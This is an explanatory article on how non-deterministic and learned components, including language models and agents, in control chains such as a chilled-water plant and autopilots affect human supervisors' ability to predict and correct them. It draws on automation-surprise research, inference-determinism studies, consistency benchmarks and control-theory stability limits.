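# Non-deterministic machine-learning components in control chains and the loss of predictability for human supervisors

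## Control chains, human supervisors and the meanings of non-determinism

Power stations, airliners, waterworks and data centres run on control chains, which are automatic controllers arranged in levels. Each controller commands the level below it and receives feedback from that level. Human supervisors sit at or near the top of the chain, where they set the goals, watch how the automatic levels behave and step in when something goes wrong. For decades engineers wrote out the behaviour of every level as rules, but some levels now contain a learned component, which got its behaviour from data or from trial and error. Its response may differ between runs, between versions, or between two inputs that look alike to a person. Supervisors intervene well only if they can foresee what the levels below will do, and each kind of variation can make those levels harder to predict.

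In a plant that supplies chilled water to a large building, a sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. A valve controller compares the reading with its target, the set point, which might be 7 °C, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. The valve's movement changes the temperature, and the sensor sends a new reading back to the controller as feedback. The US standards institute NIST lists the same parts in its glossary entry *Control Loop*: sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves, breakers and motors, and the signals that pass between them.

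One level up, a learned optimiser reads the weather, the building's heat load and the power draw every fifteen minutes and sends new set points to the valve controllers to cut the electricity bill. Above the optimiser, an operator in a control room watches temperatures and set points on a screen. The operator can change the optimiser's goal, limit the set points, or switch the optimiser off and enter targets manually.

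The lower loops move the valves automatically, and the operator in that control room only occasionally adjusts the loops from outside. This is called supervisory control. *Supervisory Control Systems* (US National Research Council, 1983) described such operators as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do," because they answer for a system that normally needs only occasional fine tuning.

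Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort the parts of an industrial control chain into levels 0 to 5, from field devices up to office networks. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model in December 2025 guidance to show where AI is or could be used.

| Purdue level | What is there | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of data for training models |
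| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process, cell or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Operator screens and control systems for one process or line | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and databases of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or give operators recommendations |
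| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business computing | Language models and AI agents for workflow, and analysis of plant and business data |

The valve controllers belong at level 1 and the operator's screen at level 2. The optimiser belongs at level 2 or level 3, depending on whether it serves one line or the whole site. Most of the agencies' examples at those two levels are advisory, meaning that a model issues an alert and a person decides what to do. An optimiser that writes set points affects the process more directly, because its output is a command. The agencies also place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, so the type of component best known for deliberate randomness is usually furthest from the valves.

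### What a supervisor has to know

A supervisor must command, monitor and correct the system, a list that Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. All three tasks draw on a mental model, which is the supervisor's beliefs about how the system works and what it will do next. In the cooling plant, the operator can use this model to anticipate that the optimiser will soon lower the water temperature because a hot afternoon is coming. If the afternoon is hot and the target has not moved, the operator can recognise a fault. The model also helps the operator choose a correction, which here is to set the target by hand and leave the valves alone, because the weather feed has probably frozen.

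Moses and Shamo distinguish the mental model from explicit knowledge, which comes from the display. In their example, a driver knows explicitly that her speedometer shows 40 miles per hour and that a sign gives the limit as 25. Her mental model includes the inference that driving above the limit can bring a fine. She needs both the explicit knowledge and the mental model to know that she is in danger of a ticket.

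No operator can know everything a large system might do, so Moses and Shamo ask for two weaker properties. The operator's knowledge must be sound, meaning that its facts and inferences are true. It must also be adequate, meaning that the operator can always tell when the system's current behaviour breaks its specification.

The first problem with a non-deterministic component, one that can give different outputs for the same recorded input, is that it can make the operator's rules unsound. Suppose the operator has learned that the optimiser raises the water temperature whenever the outside air cools. If this happens only nine times out of ten, the rule is false. The operator can fall back on a weaker rule, for instance that the target always stays between 6 °C and 9 °C. That rule may well be true, and therefore sound, but it is less adequate because it catches fewer faults. A wrong target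 of 8.5 °C, for example, now looks normal.

Supervisors also use prediction to decide where to look. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that little changes on the autopilot's indicators for long stretches of a flight, so airline pilots do not watch them continuously. Pilots have to predict when a change is due and look at the right indicator at that moment. Someone who cannot predict the change will probably be looking elsewhere when it happens.

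### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of why this position is hard. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks, largely watching the automatic system and taking over when conditions are abnormal. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than average.

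Operators of automated plants also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions ready for use, which an operator called suddenly to an automated plant does not have.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when they fail. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's further point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

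The part of Bainbridge's argument that matters most for learned components is that people cannot properly check a computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, so the person cannot check in real time whether it is deciding correctly and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it would be good enough to accept or reject one. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that if people must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. A learned optimiser tends to fail this condition by design, since much of its value lies in finding settings that the operators would not have found. It also lacks the written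 rules that let an engineer trace the decisions of a 1983 computer afterwards.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and does not measure how often the problem arises. A later review of case studies, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same ironies despite faster and more reliable technology. It relied on published and reported cases, so it could not determine how widespread the ironies were.

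### Automation surprise and mode error

When the mental model is wrong, the supervisor usually finds out late. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect, or does not do something the supervisor did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how this develops in a cockpit. A pilot enters something wrong, or the autoflight system changes its own state in response to conditions. The crew then expects the automation to do something other than what it is set to do, and for a while nothing shows the difference. Then the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Crews mostly discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, and this can leave little time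 to recover.

Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions, none of which involves chance, occur together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the automation's present and future behaviour is weak.

A common trigger is mode error. A mode is a machine configuration that determines what a given input does, and a mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is carried out in another. It occurs when a person has lost track of the mode and the same input has different effects in different modes. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, likewise trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models that lead operators to take the wrong control action.

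### Four properties that people run together

People who call a learned component "unpredictable" may have any of four things in mind. The cooling optimiser can illustrate each one.

- Non-determinism: an engineer feeds in yesterday's noon readings twice and gets a target of 7.0 °C the first time and 7.4 °C the second.
- Opacity: the answer is 7.4 °C every time, and neither the operator nor the vendor can give the reason for it.
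- Sensitivity to small input differences: an outdoor reading of 18.1 °C in place of 18.0 °C moves the target from 7 °C to 9 °C.
- Drift, a change in behaviour or accuracy over time: the same readings gave 7.0 °C in March and give 8.1 °C in September, after the vendor retrained the model.

Replay, which means running a logged decision again, tests for non-determinism. Changing the input slightly tests for sensitivity, and repeating the replay months later tests for changes in the component. A component can pass all of these tests and still be opaque, because they check its outputs and opacity concerns the reasons behind them.

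The properties also occur separately. A throw of dice is random but not opaque. A neural network with fixed internal numbers, running on software that gives repeatable arithmetic, always returns the same answer to the same input, yet may still be opaque and highly sensitive. Accuracy can drift even when the model does not change. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe models that become less accurate because new data no longer resemble the training data, for example after a change to the production process. A replay would not reveal this problem. A large language model can have all four properties at once. Its engineers usually build randomness into the output on purpose, though hardware and software can add further variation.

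Operators have difficulty telling the kinds of non-determinism apart, because in most cases they see only that the optimiser did something different today. Moses and Shamo write the state of the whole system at one instant as a triple $(s_e, s_h, s_a)$, for the environment, the human and the automation. The human can tell two such states apart only if $s_h$ differs between them. Even if the automation is deterministic, so that its output is a fixed function $f(s_a)$, its behaviour can look inconsistent to the operator. On two afternoons the screen may show the same rounded figures, so that $s_h$ is the same, while the unrounded figures inside the optimiser differ. Then $f(s_a)$ can differ as well, and the operator sees different responses to what looks like the same situation, although nothing is random. Displaying one more decimal place might solve that problem, but it would not help with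 a strictly random component, for which a display can at most show the range of likely outputs.

### Determinism and predictability come apart

Bainbridge wrote that the problems of automatic and manual control depend on how predictable the process is. Determinism differs from predictability, and the clearest evidence comes from an aircraft system with no learned component.

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777, Asiana Airlines flight 214, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude already selected on the panel, the autopilot began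 to climb instead. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, the system that manages engine thrust, into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. The speed fell below the correct 137 knots and kept falling. By the time the crew tried to abort the landing, below 100 feet, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

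Every step followed from fixed logic. The same logic would have restored speed control and held 137 knots if both pilots' flight director switches had been off at the same time, but they never were.

The NTSB counted the crew's fatigue, poor communication and poor monitoring of airspeed among the causes of the crash, so the crash alone cannot show that the autothrottle was hard to predict. FlightGlobal reported from the board's 2014 hearing that the pilot flying was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained speed. Stronger evidence came from two people who were not on board. The pilot's ground instructor had met the behaviour three times, still did not understand it and called it an anomaly. A Federal Aviation Administration test pilot, flying a 787 with a similar system, did not understand it either. Board member Robert Sumwalt replied that it was not an anomaly because Boeing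 had designed the aircraft that way. By then, 777s had flown with automatic throttles for 18 years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). Some experienced pilots had still not learned this rule, even though the system had been in service for years and its behaviour had not changed.

A simulator study by Sarter and Woods two decades earlier found something similar. Twenty airline pilots flew a mission that included an aborted takeoff. At that point, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they did not disengage it to take full manual control. Four pilots handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them said he had been trying to follow the standard procedure, without understanding what the automation was doing.

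After the Asiana crash, the board asked in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) for better documentation and training on autothrottle modes, and for a design review. Pilots could be trained on the HOLD mode because it follows rules that an engineer can write on a page. A large neural network has no comparably short set of rules for trainees to learn.

Control theorists have a formal notion of predictability that helps to explain how a fixed mechanism can surprise the people who run it. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025), which studies systems that jump between distinct states, defines a system as predictable if an observer can always foresee critical behaviour, such as a fault, before it occurs. The framework also covers the opposite aim, a system that must never reveal to an intruder that it is heading for a secret state. Predictability in this sense depends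 on both the machine and the events its observer can see, so removing a gauge may make the same machine unpredictable.

A random component can also be easy to supervise. Suppose the cooling optimiser is random, but its targets always fall within 0.2 °C of an average that the operator knows, and the building tolerates anything up to 9 °C. The operator cannot predict the next target but does not need to. This optimiser is easier to supervise than a rule-based one that holds exactly 7 °C for months and then jumps to 11 °C on a condition that no screen shows. Factories have long handled variation this way with statistical process control, which sets limits from a quantity's ordinary variation and treats only points outside them as a signal. CISA and ASD's ACSC cite it as an example of how to monitor the output of a predictive maintenance model.

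Even narrow scatter has a cost, because it hides small faults. Let the targets vary around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let a bad software update shift the average by $d$ while conditions stay the same. The average of $n$ independent targets has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift reaches three times that size once

$$n \ge \left(\frac{3\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

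With $\sigma$ at 0.2 °C and $d$ at 0.1 °C, that takes 36 targets, or nine hours at one target every fifteen minutes. If the optimiser were repeatable, replaying a logged input that the update affects would reveal the change at once.

The operator's confidence also depends on someone having measured the spread of outputs under the conditions that matter, including rare ones. A component whose outputs almost always stay within 0.2 °C but land 4 °C away once a month will show a narrow spread on most days' charts. Retraining can double the spread without changing the average, in which case the limits on the operator's screen no longer match the component in use.

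## Repeated-run tests: how much learned components vary and why

Engineers measure this spread with a repeated-run test, in which they give a component the same input many times, hold everything else as steady as they can, and count how often the outputs differ. The test doesn't involve a supervisor, so it doesn't measure whether the component does what people expect. The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 surprised its pilots, though it would probably have passed such a test.

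Most of the published evidence concerns large language models. Their figures do not apply directly to a small optimiser that writes set points, but several of the causes of variation do.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

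$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The engineer sets $T$, the temperature. Suppose an operator asks a model what to do with the chilled-water target, and the model is choosing between two tokens, "lower" with a score of 5 and "hold" with a score of 3. It answers "lower" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

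Designers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, or by recording the starting state of the random number generator and reusing it. On most commercial services, neither step makes the model repeatable, although in theory either should.

### Rounding and shared servers

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If the format kept three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would be rounded to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, has too many. Each addition can lose a little information this way, and the total loss depends on the order of the additions.

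The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, released by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example using 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$. If the computer calculates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored digits of $10^{20}$ and the first sum rounds to $10^{20}$. If it calculates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$, the large numbers cancel first and it gets 0.1. The company also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

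A neural network adds up many numbers for each token, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of its scores. Thinking Machines Lab showed that parallel processing on graphics processors (GPUs), which run these models, is not the main cause of this variation. It multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits each time. Many engineers had blamed GPUs because they believed that a GPU, which performs thousands of operations at once, adds the results in whatever order they finish.

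The order changes because the server processes requests from many users together in batches, whose size varies with demand. When a batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, that approach would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end. The split changes the order of addition, so the same prompt gets slightly different scores when the server is quiet and when it is busy.

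An engineer who had recorded the whole batch of requests could repeat the result exactly, but a user who sees only one of those requests cannot. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses significantly.

A rounding difference in the last digit usually has no effect. At temperature zero, it matters only when the two best tokens have scores so close that a tiny change reverses their order. The model then continues from a different text. Reasoning models are affected most because they write out long intermediate working before they answer, and a rounding difference early in that working can lead to a different line of reasoning.

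Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

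The effect of a rounding difference depends on what the component produces. If a small network returns a numeric set point, such as 7 °C, the difference changes it by much less than any sensor can detect. The same difference can, in rare cases, reverse the decision of a component that chooses whether to start a second chiller.

### The price of repeatable output

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was to make the GPU programs batch-invariant, meaning that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

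Other developers soon reduced the overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source server program SGLang adopted the batch-invariant approach, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34%.

On a shared server, one user's need for repeatability can slow everyone down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. The batch-invariant programs had to process the whole batch, and total output fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text at normal speed, uses a fixed-shape calculation to check the tokens that need to be repeatable, and goes back to redo any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batches so that the calculation keeps a controlled shape, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.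 *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its repeatable system adds only about 1.8% to response time. These tests used different models, machines and baselines, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. But the tests do show that a buyer can now get repeatable output without a severe loss of speed.

Server settings labelled "deterministic" do not always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism strictly. With the same model, installation, prompt and starting state of the random number generator, every run must produce the same scores down to the last bit. The paper reports tests of the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another widely used server program, in two configurations each. On the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every category of test. One vLLM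 configuration gave matching scores in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server divided the prompt into pieces of a different size. Different scores do not always lead to different tokens, so the output users see would vary less than the scores do.

Qin and colleagues built their own server program, with a computer-checked proof that it meets the definition, and its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The guarantee covers one GPU and one installation, and no longer holds if the owner changes the hardware or the compiler. It also does not cover correctness, since a program that answered every question with zeros would satisfy the definition.

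### Retraining and learning during operation

A guarantee about a fixed model holds only until the next update. Retraining uses new data and often a new random starting point, so it produces a different function. Many individual answers can change even when the vendor reports the same accuracy.

Suppose the cooling plant's engineers have 1,000 logged afternoons for which they know the right target, and the old and new versions of the optimiser each get 950 right. If both versions fail on the same 50 afternoons, the operator has lost nothing. If the failures do not overlap, the new version corrects all 50 of the old one's failures but fails on 50 other afternoons that used to go well. In general, when two versions share an error rate $e$ (of at most one half), the share of cases that switch between right and wrong can be anywhere from 0 to $2e$. Even a more accurate version can introduce new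 errors, since one that gets 960 afternoons right may fail on 40 that the old version handled correctly.

Accuracy also misses changes between two acceptable answers. If the old version set a target of 7.0 °C and the new one sets 7.4 °C, both may count as right, but an operator who has learned to expect 7.0 °C will still notice. Only a case-by-case comparison of both versions on the same inputs reveals what accuracy misses.

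Some components change without waiting for an update. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it operates, so its response depends on its history as well as on its current input. Let the cooling optimiser keep a correction $b$, which it subtracts from its target, and let it adjust $b$ every fifteen minutes by a tenth of the remaining temperature error $e_t$:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.1\,e_t$$

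One morning the building runs 1 °C warmer than the optimiser's forecast, and each degree of correction removes one degree of error. Starting from zero, $b$ reaches $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ after ten adjustments. Readings that gave a target of 7.0 °C at nine o'clock give about 6.35 °C at half past eleven. The change is deterministic, but an engineer who replays the nine o'clock readings at half past eleven will get the original target only by also restoring the old value of $b$.

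Learning during operation also interferes with the test, because each run may change the component. Testers can switch the learning off, but then they measure the spread of a frozen copy rather than of the component that runs the plant.

### When the decision itself changes

Two responses can differ in wording but agree in substance, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" do when given as Feynman's birthplace. Variation matters to a supervisor when it changes the recommendation or the action.

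In an early test, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a fictional military crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*). They collected 20 free-text answers per simulation and scored how far each pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the score, they altered other texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

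The advice varied by far more than rewording could explain, even when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.2 on the four OpenAI models. At a temperature of zero, rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning caused about as much variation in most of the models as a temperature of 0.2. Batch-invariant software would not remove that variation, because the variation comes from sensitivity to the input and not from non-determinism.

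Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 prompts to eight models, five times each. In the prompts about escalation, the model had to pick one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on 43% of these prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

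Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the disagreement may come from the changed inputs. Agreement also depended heavily on the topic. When the question was whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, the models almost always advised against it, and all five runs agreed on 99% of prompts. A consistency figure therefore applies only to a particular model and set of questions. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

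The study had no human comparison, and people are not perfectly consistent either. On a set of questions about values, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to reworded versions about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. A language model can therefore be more consistent than people, at least on short questions with fixed answers.

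*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) also found steady exam scores. Across five repetitions of questions from a project-management qualification, a model's total score varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. But the total can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as can also happen after retraining, and a supervisor usually has to deal with one answer at a time.

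AI agents carry out tasks by operating tools such as browsers and databases, so their variation shows up in actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general office and research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, each five times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent completes task $t$, their consistency score over $N$ tasks is

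$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

The consistency score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds four times in five, and only 0.04 for one that succeeds three times in five. Every model was inconsistent by this measure. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability, which also covered rewording, faults and the agents' confidence in their own work, improved only slightly. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways.

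Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so their results include deliberate sampling.

The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order, which makes it harder for a supervisor to notice a skipped step. An operator who knows that a valve test always comes before a pump start can spot a missing test at once. If the order varies, the operator can't know that the test was skipped until the task is over.

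Even the strongest models still answer easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across all the variants in a family, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same five solved every family when they had several attempts and needed only one success, so they had the ability to answer correctly.

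Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the failure rates are a poor guide to performance in everyday work. The 86% figure also combines run-to-run variation with sensitivity to small changes in the input. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than on text. General-purpose models may therefore be unreliable at reading gauges or inspecting equipment through a camera.

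These studies usually use five repetitions, which can miss much of the variation. If a model gives the same answer nine times in ten, all five runs will return that answer in 59% of tests ($0.9^5$). A five-run test would miss the split over Feynman's birthplace, where 8 in 1,000 answers differed from the rest, about 96% of the time. To be 95% confident that a deviation occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, an engineer needs about 300 runs without seeing one.

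### Small deviations over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to bring a chiller back into service, and each step matches the usual action with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that the whole sequence matches is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

In about one run in three, the operator sees at least one departure from the routine. For the whole sequence to match in 95% of runs, each step would have to match 99.74% of the time.

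Deviations are not independent when they share a cause. If the agent misreads a sensor at the start, it may do everything afterwards differently. At one extreme, all the deviations fall in the same 2% of runs, and the other 98% match throughout. At the other, no run contains more than one deviation, so the deviations are spread over $20 \times 2\% = 40\%$ of runs and only 60% match. An engineer who knows only that each of the 20 steps matches 98% of the time can therefore conclude only that between 60% and 98% of whole runs match.

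Averages over different jobs also mislead. If half the jobs always follow the routine and the other half match it at 0.96 per step, the average is still 0.98, but 72% of sequences match, compared with 67% if every job matched at 0.98.

In the Feynman test, deviations clustered at particular points where two continuations were almost equally likely. The most common response made up 7.8% of the runs. If the chance of departing from it had been the same at each of the 1,000 tokens, it would have been about 0.26% per token, and roughly 23% of the runs would have departed within the first 102 tokens, but none did. A list of the points in a restart procedure where deviations are likely would be more useful to an operator than an average rate, because it would show when to pay attention.

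### Forecasting consistency from a single run

Running every decision ten times would show how much it varies, but it would take ten times the computation, and an operator may not be able to wait. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) tried to get the same information from one run.

Researchers ran a reasoning model ten times on each question. For each run, they calculated the share of the other runs that reached the same final answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that share from the text of a single run, including its written reasoning. The repeated runs are needed only for training. After that, the copy makes each forecast in one quick pass through the text.

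They judged the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts order the runs correctly from least to most repeatable and 0 when there is no relation. On the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster scored 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same text without this training, scored only 0.22 and 0.27. Using the probability that Qwen assigned to its final answer as the forecast gave 0.21. On a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the forecaster scored 0.57, and 0.32 when the researchers withheld the written reasoning.

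The reasoning text evidently contains signs of instability that ordinary reading does not pick up. Levy and colleagues say human readers would miss these signs, as the two untrained models did, though they tested no people. If they are right, a supervisor who reads a model's reasoning to judge how stable its answer is will often be wrong.

A rank correlation measures how well the forecaster orders runs, not whether a forecast of 90% corresponds to nine runs in ten. An operator could use such forecasts to decide which recommendations to check first, but would need a further test before treating them as probabilities.

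The forecasts also depend heavily on training with similar questions. When the researchers trained the OLMo forecaster on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, the correlation fell to between 0.005 and 0.24, depending on which set they left out. Up to about 600 further training steps on the new questions raised it to between 0.19 and 0.54. That training requires many repeated runs on the same kind of case, but a plant has few examples of the rare emergencies in which its operators would most want a forecast.

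## Theory: how variation in one component spreads through a control chain

Repeated runs show how much a component's output varies, but not how that variation affects the levels above and below it. Variation that is harmless when a supervisor corrects errors gently can become dangerous when the supervisor corrects them strongly. A small model with one supervisor and one uncertain component shows the point at which this happens.

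### Correcting an error through an uncertain component

Suppose the operator of the cooling plant finds the water 1 °C too warm and asks the optimiser to remove a fraction $K$ of the error. The optimiser has a gain $g$, meaning that the temperature changes by $g$ times the amount requested. If $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, the next error is

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - Kg)\,e_t.$$

The operator expects $g = 1$. With $K = 0.8$, the error then shrinks to a fifth at each step, from 1 °C to 0.2 °C to 0.04 °C. But if an update has raised the gain to 2.6, each step multiplies the error by −1.08. The water goes from 1 °C too warm to 1.08 °C too cold, then to 1.17 °C too warm, and the swings keep growing. The error shrinks only while $Kg$ lies between 0 and 2, so with $K = 0.8$ the gain must stay below 2.5. The operator acted reasonably throughout, requesting a correction of 80% of the displayed error each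 time.

A non-deterministic component may have a different gain at every step. Let $g$ vary independently from step to step, with mean 1 and variance $s^2$. Each step then multiplies the mean squared error by $(1-K)^2 + K^2s^2$, which is less than 1 only if

$$s^2 < \frac{2-K}{K}.$$

This follows from the one-dimensional stability condition in *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020). The limit on the variance is 1.5 at $K = 0.8$ and 4 at $K = 0.4$, so a more cautious operator can tolerate a more erratic component. With a variance of 1.5, an operator who uses $K = 0.8$ does not reduce the mean squared error, while one who uses $K = 0.4$ cuts it by 40% at each step.

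A more cautious operator takes longer to correct the error. If the optimiser responds exactly as expected, an operator with $K = 0.8$ removes 99% of the error in three steps. With $K = 0.4$, this takes about nine steps, which is more than two hours at one step every fifteen minutes.

Ranade and Sahai (2017) derive the best compromise in *Control Capacity*. For a mean gain of 1, it is $K = 1/(1+s^2)$, which gives 0.4 at a variance of 1.5. An operator who corrects gently enough can in principle cope with any finite variance, as long as the error does not change when nobody acts.

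Some errors grow when nobody acts, and then caution has a limit. If the error multiplies by $a$ at each step without control, the best choice of $K$ reduces the mean squared error only when

$$s^2 < \frac{1}{a^2 - 1}.$$

The variance must stay below 2.27 for an error that grows by 20% per step, and below 0.8 for one that grows by 50%. Ranade and Sahai show that above this limit no strategy works, however it uses past observations. Control theorists call this the uncertainty threshold principle, and *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (2014) traces it to earlier work that assumed Gaussian noise.

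The average gain can also hide rare steps that have a large effect on the error. Suppose the gain is 0.8 on 98% of steps and 10.8 on the other 2%. Its mean is still 1, but its variance is 1.96. With $K = 0.8$, an ordinary step cuts the error to 36% of its size, while a rare one reverses its sign and multiplies its size by 7.6. The mean squared error grows by 29% per step, but the error in a typical run shrinks toward zero, so an operator who judged the loop by such runs would call it stable.

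Fixed bounds on the gain allow a stronger guarantee. If $g$ always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, an operator who corrects the full error each time will always at least halve it. Ranade and Sahai prove that no strategy can guarantee any reduction if $g$ has no upper limit. A firm limit on a component's response may therefore help a supervisor more than a small average spread.

### Delay and several levels

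Now suppose the operator's screen shows the error one step late. The operator keeps correcting an error that has already shrunk:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - Kg\,e_{t-1}.$$

This loop is stable only if $Kg$ is below 1, half the earlier limit. With $K = 0.8$ and the expected gain of 1, a steady error of 1 °C falls to 0.2 °C, then overshoots to −0.6 °C and −0.76 °C before starting to recover. With a delay of two steps the limit is about 0.62, so the same operator destabilises the plant even though the optimiser responds exactly as expected.

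Delay also reduces the variance that the loop can tolerate. For one step of delay, the limit becomes $s^2 < \frac{2}{K(1+K)} - 1$.

| Fraction corrected, $K$ | Error left after one step, no delay, $g = 1$ | Highest variance, no delay | Highest variance, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 4 | 2.57 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 9 | 7.33 |

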